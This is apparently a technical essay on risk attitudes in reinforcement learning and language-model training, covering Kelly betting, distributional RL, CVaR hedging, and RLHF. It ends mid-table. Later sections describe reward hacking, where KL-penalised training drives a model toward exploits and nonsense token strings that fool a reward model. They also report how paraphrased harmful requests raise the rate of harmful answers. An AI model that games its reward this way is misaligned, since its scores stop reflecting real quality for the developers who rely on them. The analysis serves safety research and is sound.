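Kelly stressed that the logarithm came from the way bets multiply, not from how the gambler values money. As the number of rounds increases, the probability that a Kelly bettor finishes ahead of someone who stakes everything approaches 1. In 2019 the physicist Ole Peters argued more broadly that people should care about growth over time because they live through one sequence of events, not the average of many. In his view, caution can be explained without assuming a dislike of risk.

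Samuelson rejected this kind of reasoning in the 1970s. An agent with linear utility prefers to stake everything, however many rounds there are, because that gives the highest mean. It will almost certainly finish behind, but the rare wins are large enough to compensate. A more cautious agent, with constant relative risk aversion of η = 2, stakes about 1/12 of its wealth. Kelly's rule is best for an agent with logarithmic utility, but the law of large numbers does not show that an agent should have that utility.

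Samuelson's reply is correct, but a linear objective has consequences that few principals would accept. An agent with linear utility would stake everything in every round on a bet that multiplies its wealth by 2.1 or 0 with equal probability. After ten rounds, its mean wealth is up 63%, but it has lost everything with probability 99.9%. Most principals care more about that probability than about the mean, and this preference is a good reason to build in caution.

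The growth argument also depends on whether the agent can spread its bets. If it stakes all its wealth each round but divides it among a hundred independent bets, its typical wealth grows by nearly 5% per round. A hundred copies of an agent don't spread their risk this way if they all bet on the same coin.

A designer who wants Kelly's rule can use ordinary risk-neutral reinforcement learning, with the logarithm of each round's growth factor as the reward. The rewards then add up to the logarithm of total growth, and the Bellman recursion for the mean applies. An entropic agent's risk aversion does not depend on its wealth. With λ = 0.01 per dollar, it stakes about $16.60 each round when it has $100, which is almost exactly the Kelly stake, and about the same amount when it has $1 million.

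## Learning the whole distribution of returns

Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate only the mean return of each action in each state. An agent cannot compute CVaR from a mean. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of the return, so the agent can apply any risk measure to it.

### The distributional Bellman equation

Let Z(s, a) be the random return of an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. It consists of the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state:

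Z(s, a) ~ R + γZ(S′, A′).

Here S′ is the next state, A′ is the action the policy takes there, and ~ means the two sides have the same distribution. Suppose an action pays 0 or 10 with equal chance and leads to a state whose return is −10 or 20 with equal chance. Without discounting, the action's return is −10, 0, 20 or 30, each with probability 25%. An ordinary algorithm would keep only the mean, 10.

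The algorithm starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces the left side with the right. Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024), in *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms*, restate the basic guarantee. If the policy is fixed, this update is a contraction, so the error shrinks with every round. The error is a Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average gap between matching quantiles of two distributions. (The quantile at level τ is the value that a fraction τ of outcomes fall below.)

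The guarantee does not cover an agent that is also improving its policy. Suppose one action returns 10 for certain and another returns 0 or 20 with equal probability. An agent that maximizes the mean can switch between them forever, which keeps changing the learned distribution even though the learned mean stays at 10.

### Bins and quantiles

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so the algorithm has to approximate it. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos introduced C51, in which a neural network assigns probabilities to 51 evenly spaced values, or bins. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) describes its update. The algorithm changes each bin's value z to r + γz, where r is the reward and γ is the discount factor, and divides the bin's probability between the two bins nearest the new value. With bins 10 apart, a reward of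 3 and γ = 0.9, a value of 10 becomes 12. The bin at 10 then gets 80% of the probability and the bin at 20 gets 20%, which keeps the mean at 12. The designer must choose the lowest and highest bins in advance, and the algorithm assigns any value beyond them to the nearest end bin. If the lowest bin is −60, the algorithm records a loss of 1,000 as a loss of 60.

Quantile regression, which Dabney and colleagues introduced in 2018, fixes the probabilities and learns the values. A network with four outputs, for example, estimates the quantiles at levels 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. It learns them by minimizing the quantile loss. If u is the target minus the estimate, the loss is

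τu if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|u| if u < 0.

At level τ = 0.125, the penalty for an estimate that is too high is seven times the penalty for one that is too low by the same amount, so the estimate settles where an eighth of the targets lie below it. Each update changes the estimate by the step size times the difference between τ and the share of targets below it.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 2 and reaches a state where the four quantiles for its next action are −10, 0, 10 and 20. With γ = 0.9, the targets are −7, 2, 11 and 20. The table shows one update with a step size of 8, which is far larger than usual.

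| Level τ | Old estimate | Share of targets below | Move | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 3 | 0.5 | −3 | 0 |
| 0.375 | 5 | 0.5 | −1 | 4 |
| 0.625 | 7 | 0.5 | +1 | 8 |
| 0.875 | 9 | 0.5 | +3 | 12 |

The old estimates were too close together, and the update spreads them out. Algorithms usually smooth the loss near zero so that the steps shrink as an estimate approaches its target.

Implicit quantile networks, also from 2018, take the level τ as an input and return the quantile at that level. Training uses randomly drawn levels instead of a fixed list.

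These algorithms are now mostly components of larger systems. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) points out that the original approach samples quantiles for every possible action, which is impossible when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. Newer systems often train two networks, a critic that learns the distribution and an actor that chooses actions. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, use quantile critics in this way for agents that learn by acting and for those that learn from stored records. Some methods, such as that of Yu and colleagues, still use bins.

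### Reading one distribution under several risk attitudes

Twenty quantiles describe the earlier risky plan exactly: one at −60, five at 8 and fourteen at 20. To apply a risk attitude, the agent multiplies each quantile by a weight that depends on its level and takes the average:

J = ∫ w(τ) Z_τ dτ, where the weights average one.

Equal weights give the mean, 13. CVaR at 30% puts a weight of 1/0.3 on the lowest 30% of levels and zero on the rest, which gives −3.3. The weight w(τ) = 2(1 − τ) gives 7.25, the value under the rank-dependent rule r(p) = p². The entropic measure has no fixed weight for each level, because its weights depend on the size of the outcomes, but the agent can still compute it from the same twenty numbers.

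A learned distribution describes the returns of one policy. A more cautious principal can use it to judge that policy, but not to determine which policy they would like best.

### Why choosing by CVaR at each step fails

Dabney and colleagues proposed using learned quantiles to choose, in each state, the action whose return distribution has the best CVaR. In 2022, Lim and Malik proved in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that this rule can fail to optimize either static or nested CVaR.

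Two of their counterexamples can be turned into a lottery with up to two coin tosses. Heads on the first toss pays 100. After tails, a second toss pays 100 for heads and nothing for tails. In the early version, the agent chooses before the first toss between the whole lottery and a sure 10. In the late version, it must play the first toss, but after tails it can take a sure 10 instead of tossing again. The agent uses CVaR at 40%.

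| Method | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR | Lottery (37.5 against 10) | Second toss (37.5 against 10) |
| Nested CVaR | Sure 10 (10 against 0) | Sure 10 (10 against 0) |
| Best CVaR in each state | Lottery (37.5 against 10) | Sure 10 (10 against 0) |

The whole lottery pays nothing with probability 25%, so its worst 40% of outcomes average (0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 100)/0.4 = 37.5. Choosing by CVaR in each state gives the same choice as the static measure in the early version and the nested measure in the late version. An agent that chooses this way and may face either version therefore optimizes neither measure. The learned distributions in this example are exact, so more data or a larger network would not help.

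Many algorithms use the rule because it is simple. Muni and colleagues list affected methods published as late as 2024. The rule can still produce useful caution. Keramati and colleagues used it in simulations of machine maintenance and of diabetes and HIV treatment, and report that its policies typically achieved a high CVaR. But a designer who relies on it cannot state what objective the agent is pursuing.

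### Repairing the rule

Lim and Malik keep the learned distributions but change how the agent chooses. Like Bäuerle and Ott's agent, theirs keeps a running total and picks the action with the smallest average shortfall from a target. In the late version of the lottery, the target is 100. After tails, the sure 10 falls short by 90 and the second toss falls short by 50 on average, so the agent tosses again, as static CVaR requires.

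The repaired method stores only one distribution for each state and action, although the best later choices may depend on the rewards the agent has already collected. Its guarantee covers only problems in which the best policy depends on the current state alone. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) adds that Lim and Malik did not prove that the learning process converges, and that their method handles only CVaR.

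*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* gives a more complete solution. Its agent learns a separate distribution for each combination of state and running total (the "stock"). Choosing actions step by step still requires a weak form of the independence condition described earlier, which CVaR fails.

If an objective does not meet this condition, step-by-step choice fails in some decision problem, even if the agent starts from the return distributions of an optimal policy. Average shortfall from a target meets the condition, so the agent minimizes that and picks its starting target to suit the CVaR level.

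In episodes of limited length, the method can also handle some objectives that no reward function can express. One such objective scores a policy 1 if its return is certain not to be negative, and 0 otherwise. This would suit a principal who finds any chance of a loss unacceptable, although no finite sample can show that a loss is impossible.

The researchers tested the idea with a neural network on a small grid. A safe cell gave a reward of 1, while a risky cell gave 3 but lay behind cells that gave −2 half the time. They trained the agent 30 times with random starting stocks, then ran each trained agent at several CVaR levels by changing only its starting stock. At low levels the agent usually went to the safe cell, and at higher levels it went to the risky one more often. In some episodes it collected nothing, which is a bad result at every level. The researchers think estimation errors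 made all actions look equally good, so the agent moved at random until it could no longer reach its target.

CVaR needs only one target. For other weights on the quantiles, Moghimi and Ku replace the target with a concave utility function. They alternate between improving the policy for that function and recomputing the function from the learned distribution of returns.

### Distributional deep hedging

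Trading desks often judge the same position under several risk attitudes. They report CVaR at levels set by regulators, keep internal limits at other levels, and revise their risk aversion over time. Most deep hedging methods require retraining whenever the risk attitude changes. In November 2026, Cherrat and colleagues proposed training a critic to learn the quantiles of a hedge's final profit or loss without specifying a risk attitude, which is chosen after training.

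Their framework covers every average of CVaRs at different levels, as well as the entropic measure. A value read from an imperfect critic is reliable only if the weights on the quantiles also have an upper limit. The error in the value is then at most the largest weight times the average error in the quantiles. CVaR at 1% puts a weight of 100 on the worst 1% of outcomes, so an average quantile error of 0.1 could change the value by as much as 10. The Wang transform, a formula from insurance, has no such guarantee because its weights grow without limit near the worst outcome. Learning CVaR directly instead is not easy, because no loss function for CVaR alone is minimized at its true value, whereas each quantile has such a loss function.

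To find good hedges, Cherrat and colleagues turn each risk-averse problem into a series of risk-neutral ones. For CVaR, they use the optimized certainty equivalent described earlier. They set the sure amount b to the α-quantile of the current policy's returns and hold it fixed while they improve the resulting expected utility.

This expected utility equals CVaR for the current policy and never exceeds CVaR for any other policy. For example, with b = 8, the amount that suits the risky plan at α = 30%, the safe plan scores 8 although its CVaR is 10. Any improvement in the expected utility therefore guarantees at least as large an improvement in CVaR. The algorithm then recalculates b for the new policy and repeats. A similar bound holds for the entropic measure.

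In the experiments, the agent hedged one 30-day option and paid trading costs of 1%. Prices followed one of three simulated models: steady volatility, changing volatility, or sudden jumps. None had a drift that the agent could bet on. Cherrat and colleagues also solved the problem by dynamic programming on a grid to get reference hedges.

Their main method, policy search, adjusts a network's trades directly on simulated paths, without a critic. With ten trading dates, it came within 2% of the reference in all twelve comparisons (three price models, each with four risk attitudes) and within 1% in nine. Only four of the twelve references had passed a check that they were accurate to within 1%, and against those four the gaps ranged from 0.0% to 1.9%. With daily trading, the gaps were 0.7% to 2.8%. When the agent could trade only in whole lots and paid a fee for each trade, policy search fell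 8% to 11% short, and methods that learn from random variations in the trades did better.

The risk attitude made a large difference to the hedge. In the model with steady volatility, a hedge trained for CVaR at 50% had a CVaR at 10% of −7.46% of the asset's price, compared with −5.25% for a hedge trained for CVaR at 10%. A hedge that reapplied CVaR at each date scored 8.4% below the static reference.

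The evidence for choosing the risk attitude after training is more mixed. When the researchers used a critic trained without a risk attitude to estimate values under nine different attitudes, the error was at most 3.8% for attitudes close to the mean, about 12% for CVaR at 1%, and about 21% for the most cautious entropic measure. All nine estimates were too optimistic.

The critic was more useful for comparing trades, because an error shared by all trades often does not change which one is best. Starting from a simple hedge, a planner that used the critic to look one trade ahead closed 79% to 95% of the gap to the reference under the entropic measure. It closed 86% under CVaR at 10% but only 28% under CVaR at 50%, and further rounds of planning made the last result worse. A desk could therefore use such a critic to choose among trades, but should not rely on it to estimate its tail losses.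 Cherrat and colleagues used no market data, so they have not tested either use on real prices.

### Chance and ignorance

The spread of a learned return distribution describes chance in the world, given the agent's policy, and not how little the agent knows. For example, an agent might have tried one action once and received 20, and tried another a million times and received 0 or 20 equally often. If it fits its quantiles to this record, the first action's quantiles will all be 20, so that action will look riskless. The second action's distribution will be wide, although the agent has almost nothing left to learn about it. An agent that maximizes CVaR will therefore choose the first action, which it has tried only once.

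More experience reduces the agent's ignorance of the return distribution but doesn't make the returns themselves less random. Keramati and colleagues measure this ignorance separately, by counting how often the agent has tried each action and applying a statistical bound on how far a sampled distribution can be from the true one. After 100 independent trials, at 95% confidence, the true probability of a return below any given level could be up to 14 percentage points higher than the observed frequency. After 10,000 trials, the margin is 1.4 points.

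Their agent uses this margin optimistically, moving probability from the worst returns to the best possible one. It moves more probability for actions it has rarely tried, which encourages it to explore them. They recommend this for settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic. Where one mistake could be catastrophic, a designer could move probability the other way, so that unfamiliar actions look worse until the agent has evidence about them.

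### Tails in deployment

Even quantiles that are exactly right can miss a disaster. If a critic has 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the number that Cherrat and colleagues used in one of their algorithms, the lowest is at about the 1.6% level. A disaster with a probability of 1% lies below that level, so all 32 quantiles can be correct without reflecting it.

Estimates of the tail also depend on few examples. Cherrat and colleagues trained hedges on limited sets of recorded paths. When only about 20 paths fell in the tail, the hedge scored 5.8% better on the training paths than on new ones. With about 1,600 paths in the tail, the difference was 0.09%. In methods that learn one step at a time, errors can also spread, because the targets for one state come from the network's own estimates for the next. If the network underestimates the losses that follow a rare state, it will underestimate the risk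 of every action that leads there.

Deployment can change the probabilities. If the risky plan's probability of disaster is 5% in training and 9% in use, its mean return falls from 13 to 9.9, while its CVaR at 10% falls from −26 to −53. Moghimi and Ku describe a further problem for an agent that learns from stored records, which is that its new policy may lead to combinations of states and actions that the records rarely contain.

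After deployment, a designer can check a learned quantile by counting how many returns fall below it. About ten of two hundred episodes should fall below the 5% quantile, so thirty would be a clear warning that the estimate is too high. The same check on the 0.1% quantile would take thousands of episodes, and the designer would discover an error only after the losses had happened.

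## Rare bad outputs in language models

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on prompts and the model's own answers. As in other reinforcement learning, these samples determine a probability measure. The way the training objective combines the answers' rewards determines a risk attitude, even if nobody chooses it deliberately.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. The scores contain errors, so developers usually add a penalty for moving far from a reference model, which is normally the language model as it was before this stage of training.

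### The usual penalty is risk-seeking

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π₀(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The usual objective is

E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

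β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best model. Its value is β log Z, which equals β log E[e^(r/β)] with the average taken over the reference model's answers. This is the entropic risk measure with λ = −1/β. Because λ is negative, the measure is risk-seeking, and its value is above the reference model's mean reward unless all the rewards are equal. As β shrinks toward zero, the value approaches the highest reward available.

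In the cautious version, an imaginary opponent moves probability towards bad outcomes. Here the trained model moves probability towards high rewards, so it actually gives those answers more often. The objective is still risk-neutral about noise in each answer's score, since only its mean counts. It favours a wide spread among the reference model's answers because training can pick out the best of them.

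It can also select for the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good one 9.9% of the time, and an exploit 0.1% of the time. The reward model assigns them rewards of 1, 2 and 10, but the exploit is worthless, so their true values are 1, 2 and 0.

| Model | Share of exploits | Mean reward | Mean true value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
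| Reference | 0.1% | 1.11 | 1.10 | 0 |
| β = 5 | 0.6% | 1.17 | 1.11 | 0.01 |
| β = 2 | 7.8% | 1.84 | 1.06 | 0.28 |
| β = 1 | 87% | 8.89 | 0.16 | 5.67 |

Optimizing a model weakly for reward improves it slightly, but optimizing it strongly ruins it while its measured reward keeps rising. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, points out that if the reference model assigns two outputs equal probability, the reward alone determines how much more often the trained model produces one than the other.

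The formula describes the model that training would produce if it ran to completion. Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the partly trained one and continue. Two such rounds at β = 2 multiply each probability by e^(r/2) twice, so they should produce the same model as one round at β = 1. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that such rounds earned about the reward the formula predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher than in a single run. The result therefore depends on how training proceeds as well as on the objective.

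### When the reward errors have heavy tails

The exploit in the table has a fixed reward of 10. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied errors with no upper limit. If the reference model's rewards have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of large values falls more slowly than exponentially, E[e^(r/β)] is infinite for every β, as it is for a cautious agent facing heavy-tailed losses. The objective then has no maximum, however strong the penalty.

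Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can then have an arbitrarily high mean reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. In their construction, the total probability of answers with rewards above a very high level t is c/t. These answers add at least about c to the mean, however high t is. The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, in which the probability of exceeding x is 1/x³, with an exponential tail, in which it is e^(−x).

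| Level t | Probability given to rewards above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail | Order-2 Rényi, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence falls towards zero as the exploits become rarer and more extreme, while with the exponential tail it stays near 10. The model with the heavy tail can therefore get a huge reward from a few absurd answers and be no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

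They also prove that if an answer's error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the mean true value without limit. Independence is a strong assumption. It fails in the earlier example, where the largest error belongs to the worthless answer and the true value collapses even though no reward exceeds 10.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On 16,000 answers from a chat model, one reward model's scores were close to the light-tailed normal distribution. A search for high-scoring text found a sequence that scored 2.24 against an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never produce it. A model that produced it 1% of the time would raise the mean reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 from the chat model. Heavy tails do not seem to be the main danger, at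 least for these reward models.

A developer can rule out the problem by capping the reward, but a cap also changes the agent's risk attitude. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose capped reward would not reflect the size of its largest gains and losses.

Another remedy is to penalize large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergence. The order-2 version is log E[(π/π₀)²], where the expectation is over the reference model's answers. In the table, this penalty rises as the exploits become more extreme.

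For a fixed limit on order-2 divergence, the best model gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · max(r(y) − t, 0), where the limit determines the threshold t. For a given π₀(y), probability therefore grows linearly with reward above t instead of exponentially. In the example with three kinds of answer, t = 1 gives 92% good answers and 8% exploits, for a true value of 1.83. A model trained with the KL penalty to the same KL divergence from π₀ gives exploits about 45% of the time and has a true value of 0.66. But a looser limit raises t, and once t passes 2 the model gives only exploits.

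Zhang and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to the power of 6, 8 or 10, and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Under the KL penalty, quality rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it mostly rose and levelled off. They saw the same contrast when they trained a model to exploit a reward model by finding high-scoring strings of tokens, which may be nonsense. In that test, the KL-trained model's rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, so light tails on ordinary answers do not guarantee light tails after training.

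The comparison somewhat favours the Rényi penalty, because Rényi divergence increases with its order and using β = 1 for every order therefore penalizes movement more heavily at higher orders. The comparison also measured quality with another reward model, which may have its own exploitable errors.

### Training on the worst answers

A developer who wants fewer very bad answers can replace the mean reward with CVaR, the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) generate a batch of answers and update the model only on those with the lowest returns. They start with the full batch and gradually discard the better answers, because a model trained only on failures has few successes to learn from.

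They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue film reviews positively and toxic text politely. On the most negative review prompts, the mean sentiment score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse training. The scores varied a lot across the three training runs. The gains on toxic text were smaller but steadier, from 1.69 to 2.06 on one dataset and from 2.56 to 2.83 on another. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a sample of text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on positive reviews, a small loss of fluency.

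This method takes the worst cases from all prompts and answers together. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead computes CVaR over the answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts. The two objectives can favour different improvements. Suppose half the prompts are hard and always get answers worth 2. The other half are easy, and nine in ten of their answers are worth 10 and the rest are worth 0.

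| CVaR at 50% | Prompts and answers together | Within each prompt, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Answers to hard prompts improve from 2 to 3 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Easy prompts no longer get answers worth 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

A developer worried about prompts that the model handles badly every time should compute conditional value at risk (CVaR) over the outputs from all prompts together. If the concern is an occasional terrible answer to a routine question, the developer should compute CVaR separately for each prompt.

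Liu and colleagues also let the user choose α after training. Their model takes α as an input, and a small network uses it to mix five sets of extra parameters. These add about 1% to the size of a 70-million-parameter model and 8% to its training time. They trained the model at five risk levels from 10% to 90% and tested it at levels in between. The table compares it with two models trained at fixed risk levels with Chaudhary and colleagues' method. Higher scores are better.

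| Task | Measured on the worst | Trained at α = 10% | Trained at α = 90% | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| | 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Avoiding harm | 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
| | 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.19 |
| Avoiding toxicity | 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.105 |
| | 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 | −0.083 |

Training at 10% greatly improved the worst answers on all three tasks. It also improved the broader average on two of them, and lowered it only for film reviews, by 0.10, which is within the variation between the five runs. This suggests that caution can come with little loss in average score, but the harm and toxicity scores don't measure usefulness, so a model could do well on them by saying very little.

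A limit on mean harm is a weaker safeguard, because many harmless answers can offset a few terrible ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the trained model's whole distribution of harm with the reference model's. If the trained model's harm is no higher at any quantile, it is also no higher under CVaR or any other fixed weighting of the quantiles, so the developer need not choose one. The paper reports that this method produces less harmful answers than training with a limit on mean harm, with competitive helpfulness.

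But their training constraint is looser than that ideal, because it adds up the reductions in harm across quantiles and ignores the quantiles where harm increases. If the reference model always causes harm of 2, a model that causes no harm 99% of the time and harm of 100 the other 1% scores a reduction of 1.98, close to the maximum of 2. A developer using this constraint should check the upper quantiles of harm separately.

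### Rewarding the best of several attempts

For some tasks, one excellent answer is worth any number of failures. In 2025 and 2026, researchers trained models for reasoning and discovery with objectives that reward the best of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% with either one attempt or ten. A model that solves every problem 20% of the time scores 20% with one attempt and 89% with ten. The objective also changes which problems most influence training. With ten attempts, a small increase in the chance of solving a problem on each attempt raises the expected score over 450 times as much when that chance is 1% as when it is 50%.

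Rewarding the best of k tries is a risk-seeking, rank-dependent rule. The earlier risky plan, which pays 20, 8 or −60, has a mean of 13, but the better of two independent tries averages 18.75. That figure is relevant only if the worse try does no harm. An agent that carried out the plan ten times would have a 40% chance of at least one disaster.

Risk-seeking training therefore suits tasks such as finding a proof or a faster program, where failed attempts are harmless and a reliable checker can identify the best one. Risk-averse training suits a model whose every answer reaches a user or triggers an action. An unreliable checker removes the advantage of many attempts. If the reference model produces an exploit once in a thousand answers and the checker scores exploits above other answers, choosing the highest-scoring of a thousand answers selects an exploit 63% of the time.

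### Estimating the probability of a rare answer

To check whether training worked, a developer has to measure how often bad answers still occur. Direct sampling is slow because even if three million independent answers contain no failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in a million. At a rate of one in a million, a model that answers a million queries a day has a 63% chance of failing at least once on any given day.

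Importance sampling speeds this up with a change of measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers common. They sample n answers from the unsafe version, whose probabilities are q, and estimate the original model's probability of harm as

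(1/n) Σ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ).

Here p is the original model's probability of the answer, and h is 1 if a judge model rates the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose a single harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 2 under the unsafe one. Each time it appears in a sample from the unsafe model, it counts as 0.0002, the ratio of the two probabilities. About 250 of 500 such samples will contain it, which gives the correct estimate of 0.0001. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, they would probably not contain it.

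Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. They also used importance sampling, which draws answers from an unsafe version of the model and reweights them by how likely the original model is to give them. This generally matched the estimates from the large samples with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Direct sampling could not confirm the estimates for much smaller probabilities, such as one of 5 in a trillion. If the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harm that the original model can produce, the estimate will usually be too low.

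This method requires access to the model's weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only prompts and responses. They draw random vectors and use a second model's vocabulary to convert each into a string of 40 tokens. The resulting distribution of prompts is exact and repeatable, but it does not imitate what users write. They then look for prompts that waste computing power by making a model produce at least 20,000 tokens.

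The search uses sequential Monte Carlo, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. In a test of Qwen3-14B, the longest 10% of responses to the first 1,000 prompts had at least 440 tokens. The method generated variations on the prompts that produced those responses and kept the variations whose responses also passed 440 tokens. In the resulting set, 10% of responses passed 645 tokens. After another round of variations, 33% passed 20,000. The estimated probability of a response that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33, or about 0.33%, from 2,800 queries.

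Direct sampling would have found about nine such prompts with the same number of queries, so the method saves few queries here, though it saves more when the event is rarer. It estimated a probability of 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, from 3,700 queries, and 1.3% for GPT-5.4. The method agreed with direct sampling in four comparisons, but Eshra and colleagues have not validated it for much smaller probabilities.

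### Why the prompt distribution must be stated

Eshra and colleagues repeated their tests on the same models with prompts built from a different model's vocabulary. The estimated probability of an overlong response fell from 31% to 1.8% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 55% to 0.9% for another model.

Ordinary rewording can change the chance of a harmful answer even more. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance of answering the paraphrase most likely to get an answer.

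The overall rate of harm is an average over prompts,

P(harm) = Σ D(x) · P(harm | x),

where D(x) is the share of queries that use prompt x. Suppose users send only those two wordings. If one user in a million chooses the riskier one, harm occurs about once in 900,000 queries. If one in a thousand does, it occurs about once in 5,000. "One in a million" therefore means nothing until the developer states which prompts the average covers and how often each occurs.

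Angell and colleagues also used some of their paraphrases to accurately predict the highest risk among the others. But they split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. Predicting the risk of requests on new subjects would be harder.

No fixed distribution of prompts describes what an attacker will send, because an attacker can look for the riskiest wording and send it repeatedly. If a paraphrase produces a harmful answer 19% of the time, ten attempts would produce at least one harmful answer 88% of the time.

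## Choosing a risk attitude on behalf of other people

A developer who trains a model on its worst answers, or on the best of several attempts, also decides how much risk the model's users will bear. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the new restaurant and are certain they can get one at the mediocre restaurant. Nate tries the new restaurant, and Kate books the mediocre one. An AI assistant that knew only their beliefs and values could not tell which restaurant to choose for each of them.

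Some philosophers hold that an agent choosing for others should be risk-neutral about whatever is ultimately valuable, such as the number of lives it saves. Others think it should copy the risk attitude of the person it serves, or be cautious unless that person has accepted the risk.

### Independence and averaging

The main theoretical argument for risk neutrality starts from the independence condition described earlier, under which mixing each of two gambles with the same chance of something else cannot change which is better. The economist Maurice Allais proposed a test of it in 1953.

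| | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Bet B | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Bet C | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Bet D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B, and D to C. A and B have the same prize in the 89% column, and so do C and D. In the other two columns, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D, and no assignment of utilities to the prizes fits most people's choices. Defenders of independence treat those choices as a mistake. Critics such as Buchak reply that a person can reasonably care about a feature of the whole gamble, such as A's guarantee of a million dollars.

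Accepting independence doesn't commit us to risk neutrality, because an expected-utility maximizer can value each additional life saved less than the one before. Such an agent can satisfy independence and still prefer saving 100 people for certain to a 50% chance of saving 210. Risk neutrality in lives also requires that each additional life saved adds the same value. That is plausible for lives, since the hundredth person has as much to lose as the first, but it is rarely true of money.

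A more practical argument is that gains and losses average out over many gambles. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, for an average gain of $125. Like Samuelson's colleague, many people would refuse one toss but accept a hundred, which together lose money only about 7% of the time. AI agents may make many more decisions than people can, so Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that even cautious people might start to behave more like expected-value maximizers.

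Averaging over many gambles helps a person only if that person bears many of them. If an agent tosses one coin for each of a hundred users, the group will probably gain, but about fifty users will lose $750 each. Those users can reasonably object unless they will face many more such gambles or the winners compensate them.

### Many copies of one model

Averaging also requires the gambles to be largely independent. Copies of one model share the same parameters, so they tend to react to the same news in the same way and to make the same mistakes. If each of n bets has a standard deviation of σ, and each pair of bets has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is

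nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The table applies this to a hundred of the coin tosses, which have a mean total gain of $12,500 in every row.

| Correlation between bets | Standard deviation of total | Chance of losing money overall |
|---|---|---|
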